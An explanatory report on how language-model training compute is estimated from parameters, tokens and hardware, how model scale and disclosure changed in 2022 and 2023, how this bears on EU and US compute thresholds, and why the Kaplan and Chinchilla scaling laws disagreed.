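# The growth of language models in 2022 and 2023 and what it meant for regulators' compute thresholds

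## What are parameters, training tokens and training compute?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is an early and well-documented example. Developers train such a model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over an enormous amount of text. The amount of arithmetic used to train the largest models grew fast during 2022 and 2023. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union wanted a simple way to pick out the models that deserved oversight, and they chose to use this amount. To follow the growth or judge the laws, a reader needs to know how people count a model's parameters, the tokens it processes in training and the operations that training takes.

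### Parameters and tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large collection of numbers, the parameters, in a particular arrangement, the architecture. Training adjusts the parameters little by little so that the model's predictions improve. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. In formulas, N stands for the number of parameters. The usual architecture is the transformer, a stack of layers in which most of the computation is multiplying incoming numbers by large tables of parameters.

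Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may take one token and a rare word several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its dataset of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

The number of training tokens, D, is the number that the model processes during training, and this can differ a good deal from the size of the text collection. GPT-3 shows how. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, list sources that add up to roughly 500 billion tokens, but the training run processed only 300 billion. The developers favoured the sources they thought better: the run passed over the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia 3.4 times and over less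 than half of the filtered web pages. A repeated token costs as much arithmetic as a fresh one, so repeats count towards D. (Some papers, that of Kaplan and colleagues among them, use the same letter for the size of the collection.)

### Pre-training and post-training

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in the large general text collection, and the training program corrects the parameters according to how wrong the predictions were. The model acquires its general knowledge in this stage. Post-training is everything developers do to the parameters afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training program adjusts the parameters according to each answer's score. When the scores derive from people's judgements of the answers,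 the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Training compute, written as C in formulas, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, whereas EU law also counts fine-tuning and other work that improves the model before release. In 2024, including this later work made little difference to the total. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning that year at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Those percentages reflect what developers did at the time, and nothing in the methods themselves keeps post-training small.

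### FLOP and FLOP/s

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A floating-point number is a whole number with a scale attached, so a computer can hold 12.345 as 12345 × 10^-3. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. A slow chip can therefore perform more operations in a year than a fast one can in a day.

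The notation can be confusing because many writers use "FLOPs" or "flops" for the total, while others use "FLOPS" for the speed. Brown and colleagues, for instance, label a column of totals "flops". An older unit, the petaflop/s-day, looks like a speed but is a total, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

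### Why training takes about 6ND operations

The standard estimate of training compute multiplies the parameters by the tokens and the result by six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from counting the operations the computer performs for each token during training. The model first computes its prediction, which is called the forward pass. Each parameter acts as a weight on a connection. The computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token.

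The training program then runs the backward pass, working from the last layer to the first to find how each parameter contributed to the error. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, so that it can correct them. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, and uses the result to continue the process in the layer before. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, explains that each of these calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass through the same layer. Together they add 4N, bringing the total to 6N for one token and 6ND for D tokens.

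Updating the parameters adds very little to the compute count. Training programs collect corrections over a large batch of tokens before applying them, so the computation for each update is spread over many tokens. For the full-size GPT-3, the batch was 3.2 million tokens.

For GPT-3 the sum is:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11 parameters) × (3 × 10^11 tokens) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23, because they start from the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters.

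The rule is an approximation, and its largest omission is part of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate each token to the others in the passage. Some of that work involves no parameters, so a count based on N misses it. Brown and colleagues ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models they were comparing. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted work adds only about 1.4% to the forward pass for a model with GPT-3's dimensions and its window of 2,048 tokens (the longest passage it could take in at once). But that percentage grows in proportion to the window. If the same model trained on passages of 128,000 tokens, the omitted work would equal nearly 90% of the work the rule counts, and 6ND would greatly underestimate the total.

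The same method of counting applies to post-training. Fine-tuning again takes about 6N operations per token. Reinforcement learning takes more because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N per token for generating the answers, 2N for running them through a reference copy of the model, and 6N for learning from them, for a total of 10N, or 8N without the reference copy.

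### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts perform no operations for that token, so the N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters, those used to process any one token. Using the total number of parameters would give far too high a figure for training compute.

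*UberWeb*, a 2026 paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large in its appendix with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. With the active count, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total count would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
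|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The middle row, also from *UberWeb*, shows Qwen3-8B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than five times the compute to train, because it was trained on 120 times as many tokens. Trinity Large has fifty times the parameters of Qwen3-8B but took somewhat less compute to train. An outsider can therefore infer little about a model's training compute from its parameter count alone.

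*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) compared several models and found that those that activate only some of their parameters had many more parameters than the others but used far fewer operations in total. One of them, Google's GShard, needed about 45 times fewer processor-years than GPT-3.

### Counting from the chips

Developers do not always publish N and D. An outsider who knows what hardware they used can come at the total from the other side:

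C ≈ number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

Heim and Koessler give the simplest case, in which one A100, an NVIDIA processor for AI work, runs for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take a single chip about 32 years.

No real chip keeps up its peak speed in training, which is why the formula includes utilisation, the share of the peak that a training run actually achieves. Processors wait for numbers to arrive from memory, or from other chips across a network, and developers cannot divide every calculation evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. At 30%, the 32 years become about 107. A thousand A100s at the same utilisation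 would finish in between five and six weeks. (OpenAI in fact used an older chip, the V100.)

Epoch AI's documentation also estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI reported training for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the number of chips multiplied by the days each one ran). A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at an assumed utilisation of 30% the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

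This estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. If the true utilisation were 50%, the estimate would be two-thirds higher. The peak speed is also uncertain, because a chip works faster on numbers stored with fewer digits, and papers sometimes omit which format was used. For one medical model, MedBERT, Epoch AI estimates that missing details like these could change the result by a factor of four. It therefore prefers to count operations from the architecture and the data when it has enough information.

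### Orders of magnitude and legal thresholds

Quantities this large are written using powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and computer notation writes it as 1e25. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much computation as 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is one and a half orders of magnitude below 10^25, so a training run would need about 32 times GPT-3's compute to reach 10^25.

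Many of the errors above are small on this scale. Leaving out a few per cent for attention does not matter when comparing models that differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and even a wrong guess about utilisation seldom changes the overall comparison. The errors do matter when a model's estimate is close to a legal threshold.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as notifying the authorities and reporting the results of safety tests. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a former US executive order set one at 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler say the threshold should be used as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Crossing it does not establish that a model is dangerous. Developers estimate their own training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose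 AI models* (2025) allow them to base the estimate on the model's architecture or on the chips used, provided that in their best judgement it is accurate to within 30%.

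## How large did language models become in 2022 and 2023?

In April 2022 Google published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In December 2023 Google DeepMind released Gemini Ultra, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times PaLM's. Over the same period, most models with published sizes became smaller.

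The table below covers the best-known large models from GPT-3 to the end of 2023. The dates are publication dates, which can come long after training. DeepMind, for example, trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but didn't describe it until December 2021 (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). Compute figures marked "6ND" come from applying that formula to the same row. The entries for PaLM and Chinchilla follow the appendix of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). For OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B, LLaMA-65B, Yi-34B, Inflection-2 and Qwen-72B, the table gives the commonly cited figures.

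| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's disclosure | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI (US) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | Full | No |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 6.31 × 10^23 | Full | No |
| Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA (US) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 (6ND) | Parameters and tokens | No |
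| Mar 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind (UK) | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 | Full | No |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google (US) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10^24 | Full | No |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta (US) | 175 billion | 180 billion in the text collection | above 10^23 | Full | To researchers, on request |
| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience (international) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 (6ND) | Full | Yes |
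| Aug 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University (China) | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 (6ND) | Full | Yes |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA-65B | Meta (US) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 (6ND) | Full | To researchers, on request |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | **Undisclosed** (1.8 trillion in unofficial reports) | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed** (outside estimate 2 × 10^25) | None | No |
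| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Google (US) | **Undisclosed** (340 billion in press reports) | **Undisclosed** (3.6 trillion in press reports) | **Undisclosed** (7.3 × 10^24 from the press figures) | None | No |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta (US) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 (6ND) | Full | Yes |
| Sep 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.76 × 10^24 | Full | Yes |
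| Nov 2023 | Yi-34B | 01.AI (China) | 34 billion | about 3 trillion | 6 × 10^23 (6ND) | Parameters and tokens | Yes |
| Nov 2023 | Inflection-2 | Inflection AI (US) | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed** | about 10^25 | Compute only | No |
| Nov 2023 | Qwen-72B | Alibaba (China) | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 (6ND) | Parameters and tokens | Yes |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind (US and UK) | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed** (outside estimate 5 × 10^25) | None | No |

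### How far the published figures agree

Even for the documented models, two sources often give different totals, usually because they count different things. For Gopher, Rae and colleagues at DeepMind report 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 5.46 × 10^23. DeepMind's total includes rematerialisation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and computing them again when the backward pass needs them. This adds the equivalent of a forward pass, or 2N operations per token on top of the usual 6N, so DeepMind puts the increase at 33%. The two sources also use different token counts, 300 billion in DeepMind's case and 325 billion in the other. DeepMind calls its figure a lower bound because it leaves out development work and computation lost to interruptions.

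Recomputation probably explains a similar gap for Megatron-Turing NLG. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. It also reports that 3,360 A100 chips, each performing 113 trillion operations per second, took 44.4 seconds to process a batch of 3.9 million tokens. That makes 1.69 × 10^19 operations per batch, whereas 6N times the number of tokens gives 1.25 × 10^19. The chips did about 35% more arithmetic than the formula gives, very close to what one extra forward pass would add. Including this extra arithmetic, the whole run took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

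The gap between estimates is wider for LaMDA, Google's 137-billion-parameter conversational model. *LaMDA* (2022) calculates training compute from hardware use. Google ran 1,024 of its own processors for 57.7 days, each at 56.5% of its peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second, for a total of 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP, the result of the 6ND formula for 674 billion tokens. The second total is 56% higher than the first, well outside the 30% margin that the European Commission now allows in developers' own estimates.

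The same appendix also contains plain mistakes. It lists a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic at 2.65 × 10^22 FLOP, less than its figure for Anthropic's 12-billion-parameter model, although both were trained on 850 billion tokens. The formula gives 2.65 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, so the published number is almost certainly too low by a factor of ten.

The models rank in broadly the same order under either count. PaLM took four times as much compute as Gopher and about twice as much as Megatron-Turing NLG, even using the higher count for each of those two models.

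### Smaller models, more text, more compute

Until early 2022, developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. Rae and colleagues trace this growth from BERT (345 million parameters) through GPT-2 (1.5 billion) and T5 (11 billion) to GPT-3 (175 billion). Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were larger still. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on slightly fewer tokens, or half a token per parameter compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

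DeepMind trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. DeepMind's researchers had concluded that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they used. PaLM came out a month later and still followed the older practice, with 1.4 tokens per parameter. Most of the documented models of 2023 were closer to Chinchilla's 19. LLaMA-65B had about 22, Llama 2 had 29, Qwen-72B had 42 and Yi-34B had almost 90.

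Falcon-180B is the clearest example of the three quantities growing at different rates. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released it in September 2023. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) describes it as the first publicly documented model of GPT-3's size to follow the new advice about training text. Training used up to 4,096 A100 chips and 43,500 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 3.76 × 10^24 FLOP.

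| | PaLM (April 2022) | Falcon-180B (September 2023) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | 180 billion | one third |
| Training tokens | 780 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4.5 times |
| Training compute | 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.76 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 times |

Falcon-180B has only 3% more parameters than GPT-3, but training it took twelve times the compute, almost entirely because the run was longer. Yi-34B has a fifth of GPT-3's parameters but took about twice as much compute to train.

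Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, eight times as much as PaLM eleven months earlier, and that Gemini Ultra took 2.5 times as much as GPT-4 nine months later. Compute had also grown eightfold from GPT-3 to PaLM, but over 23 months. These intervals are too few to establish that growth was speeding up, and the later estimates have wide margins of error.

The 2023 models with published parameter and token counts took between about 5 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On the available figures, four models took more: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. Their developers published neither count. Almost all the growth beyond PaLM's level was therefore in models whose training compute outsiders could not check.

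### The end of disclosure

Developers had been much more open shortly before. Brown and colleagues reported the parameters, tokens and operations for all eight sizes of GPT-3. DeepMind disclosed more about Gopher. Rae and colleagues reported the operations for training and for each group of tests, the type and number of chips, the 920 hours of training, the data centre's location (the US state of Georgia) and estimated emissions of 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

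OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI also withheld other details of the architecture, the hardware, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It attributed all these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of openness.

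OpenAI also withheld absolute compute figures from its charts. One of its main results was that it could predict GPT-4's final error on a body of computer code from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI plotted this result against training compute, but on a scale where GPT-4's own compute equals 1. The chart therefore shows what fraction of GPT-4's compute each smaller model used, but not how many operations any of them took.

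*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI added image understanding to GPT-4 in September 2023 and released GPT-4 Turbo in November. OpenAI told customers that GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens at once and that its knowledge ran to April 2023, but again did not publish the model's size.

Google published PaLM's parameter and token counts in April 2022 but withheld both for PaLM 2 in May 2023. Press reports soon put PaLM 2 at 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. If these figures were right, PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM but took almost three times the compute to train. Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, was a partial exception among the companies training the largest models because it gave a compute total for Inflection-2, though no parameter or token count.

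The lack of disclosure also affected other developers. Almazrouei and colleagues complain that companies had published little about the most advanced recent models and that this was holding back research. They present their account of Falcon-180B as a deliberate contrast and call it the largest openly documented pre-training run. The table above makes that claim plausible. If it is correct, the largest run anyone could study in detail had used about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

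Outsiders tried to fill the gap, but their guesses about GPT-4's parameter count varied enormously. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) works from the scaling curve in OpenAI's report. Assuming that GPT-4 followed the relationship Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, it estimates about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts design, which would need far less text for its size, it estimates about 2 trillion tokens and 1.1 trillion parameters, less than a fifteenth of the first parameter count.

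The larger guess of 17 trillion parameters seems too high, because training a dense model of that size on 28 trillion tokens would require 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 140 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. It is also doubtful, according to the paper itself, that so much text was available. The most widely repeated figure is 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil (2024) uses it in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* without naming a source, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, even a correct parameter total would not be enough to determine its training compute.

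Erdil also shows how analysts came to estimate the size of undisclosed models from their prices and speeds. Larger models are slower and more expensive to run. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for its successor GPT-4o, which also produced text about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. From these facts and a model of what the chips cost to run, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, or roughly an eighth as many as the original GPT-4. He dates the shift towards smaller leading models to 2023. The method depends on a guess about the company's profit margin, and it can't be used to estimate how much text the model processed in training.

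### More laboratories and more countries

In 2020 very few organisations could train a model of GPT-3's size, but that changed quickly. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Epoch AI's Rahman, Owen and You (2024) list every AI model they could find that was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total. The two earliest, from 2017, were versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Two more followed in 2020, Google's chatbot Meena and GPT-3. (The article's summary gives eleven for that year, which does not match its text.) Another 21 followed in 2022 and 42 in 2023. By the end of March 2024 the list had 81 models from 18 countries, and 69 of them were language models.

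| Where the developers were based | Models above 10^23 FLOP, to March 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 43 |
| China | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 6 |
| Other single countries | 10 |
| Collaborations across countries | 3 |

DeepMind built all six of the British models. Google merged DeepMind with its own AI team in April 2023, and Rahman and colleagues class the combined group's models, including Gemini Ultra, as collaborations across countries. China's share of the list had been rising. Chinese developers included established companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, new firms such as DeepSeek and Baichuan, and Tsinghua University. Companies working alone built 71 of the 81 models, and universities working alone built two. A training run of 10^23 FLOP cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars at December 2023 cloud prices, and the leading runs needed hundreds of times as much compute.

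The spread began with attempts to reproduce GPT-3. Almazrouei and colleagues describe a "scaling frenzy" after about a year. They name Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Huawei's PanGu-Alpha among the first followers. OPT-175B and BLOOM followed in 2022 and, unlike GPT-3, had weights that people outside the developing organisation could obtain. Meta's OPT-175B, released two years after GPT-3, was the first open-weight model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

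Open weights soon became common at that scale, but not among the largest models. Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of their 81 models were downloadable, including twelve from China. Of the 38, 86% were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and Falcon-180B used the most. Almazrouei and colleagues estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 18 months of growth in training compute, and judged that the gap was not widening. Falcon-180B, their own model, fits that estimate. It passed PaLM's training compute 17 months after PaLM appeared, when GPT-4 had already been out for half a year.

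The largest models were also hard for individuals to run, even when their weights were open. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports that Falcon-180B needs at least 320 gigabytes of memory to run well, compared with 15 for the smallest Falcon model. It notes that this removes one of the main attractions of open models, which is that people can run them on ordinary computers. Organisations with their own servers could use and modify Falcon-180B, but few individuals could.

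All these counts cover only models with enough public information to estimate their training compute. Rahman and colleagues searched in fifteen languages besides English, and found many models they had not heard of by searching the Chinese-language web. They also kept a second list of 86 models that might have exceeded 10^23 FLOP but whose developers had not published enough to confirm it. With those included, the United States still led, but Anthropic and Alibaba moved up the ranking of developers.

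## Why did training data start to grow faster than parameter counts?

Falcon-180B had a third of PaLM's parameters but 4.5 times as much training text. Developers moved in this direction for two reasons. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the large models of the day had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. The same compute would produce a better model if developers made it smaller and trained it on more text. A year later, demand for chatbots made the cost of running a model much more important, so developers began training small models, which are cheaper to run, on even more text than DeepMind's result called for.

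### The Kaplan scaling law

Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the parameters (N) has to halve the training tokens (D). To find the best split, researchers compare models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 13.5%.

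A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the parameters, the tokens or the compute. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted theirs to models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as the model had enough text. For the best use of a growing compute budget C, they found:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

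The sign ∝ means "grows in proportion to". With ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. With a thousand times the compute, a developer should use about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that a large model learns more from each token than a small one, so it reaches the same loss after less text. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". It therefore seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

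"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also predicted that its own law would eventually break down. Under the law, the amount of training text grew so slowly with compute that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss achievable with that much text. The paper estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, Microsoft and NVIDIA described Megatron-Turing NLG, a model trained with that much compute.

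Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, say the scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Successive models were larger, but each was still trained on about 300 billion tokens of text.

### DeepMind's 400 training runs

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. In the table, the best number of parameters grows in proportion to Cᵃ and the best number of tokens in proportion to Cᵇ.

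| Method | What the researchers did | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training curves | Trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2. Fixed budgets | Chose nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each and found the size with the lowest loss | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 3. Fitted formula | Fitted one equation for the loss to the final results of all these runs | 0.46 | 0.54 |
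| Kaplan and colleagues, for comparison | | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many of each. The researchers repeated the fixed-budget method on a different collection of web pages, where a was 0.50, and on computer code, where it was 0.53.

DeepMind also compared the two laws at a budget of 10^21 FLOP. The Kaplan law predicted that the best model would have 4.7 billion parameters, while DeepMind's predicted 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model of approximately each size, and the smaller one had the lower loss.

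The training-curve method gives these compute-optimal combinations:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

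Every row of the table has between 20 and 23 tokens per parameter, which is where the rule of thumb that developers should use about 20 comes from. Under this rule, GPT-3 should have been trained on twelve times as much text. Falcon-180B almost matches the row for 175 billion parameters. A compute-optimal model of Gopher's size would have needed almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, which the EU later chose as its threshold.

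*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards.

### The loss formula, worked for Gopher and Chinchilla

The equation in DeepMind's third method is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Adding parameters reduces only A/N^α, so a very large model trained on little text still has the extra loss from limited text.

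DeepMind tested its result by training Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues give its training text as 1.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 1.34 trillion in the table of models above. The formula gives these losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
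| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited parameters (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's shortage of text adds almost five times as much to its predicted loss as its shortage of parameters does. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but its extra text lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla also used 17% more compute by the 6ND count, but this explains little of the difference. If Gopher had used the same compute by training on 350 billion tokens, its predicted loss would still have been higher than Chinchilla's, at 1.98.

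The difference of 0.05 applies to every token the model predicts, and the gap on tests was large. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, worse in four and equally well in two. In 2021 a group of forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. On a reading-comprehension test written for high-school students, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%.

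The comparison was not perfectly controlled. DeepMind also used a better optimiser (the method that turns errors into corrections of the parameters) for Chinchilla and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone improved the results. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of plain text prediction. They had only these two large runs to compare. Still, gains this large would be hard to attribute to the optimiser, and they were in the direction predicted from hundreds of smaller runs.

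### Why the two laws disagreed

DeepMind argued that OpenAI's learning-rate schedule had distorted the fit by making training on less text seem less effective than it was. The learning rate sets how large a correction the training program makes at each update, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. OpenAI had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all its runs. A run that stopped much earlier never reached the low learning rates at the end, so it looked worse than it would have with a schedule of its own length. DeepMind also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

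Later work confirmed that small models were part of the problem but found little support for the explanation based on schedules. Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's method with 16 sizes of model, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected one thing at a time. Their results on a collection of web text were:

| Set-up, each row keeping the earlier corrections | Exponent a |
|---|---|
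| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the operations in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Tuning the batch size, learning rate and optimiser to each size of model | 0.50 |

OpenAI's count of computation left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This makes little difference in a large model, but in the smallest ones it omitted roughly 90% of the arithmetic. OpenAI's warm-up also lasted for 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the entire optimal training run for many small models. Those models needed extra text to complete the warm-up and larger models did not, so the best amount of text appeared to grow slowly with compute. When the researchers gave every run its own schedule for lowering the learning rate, as DeepMind had proposed, the exponent relating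 the best model size to compute moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. They reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all.

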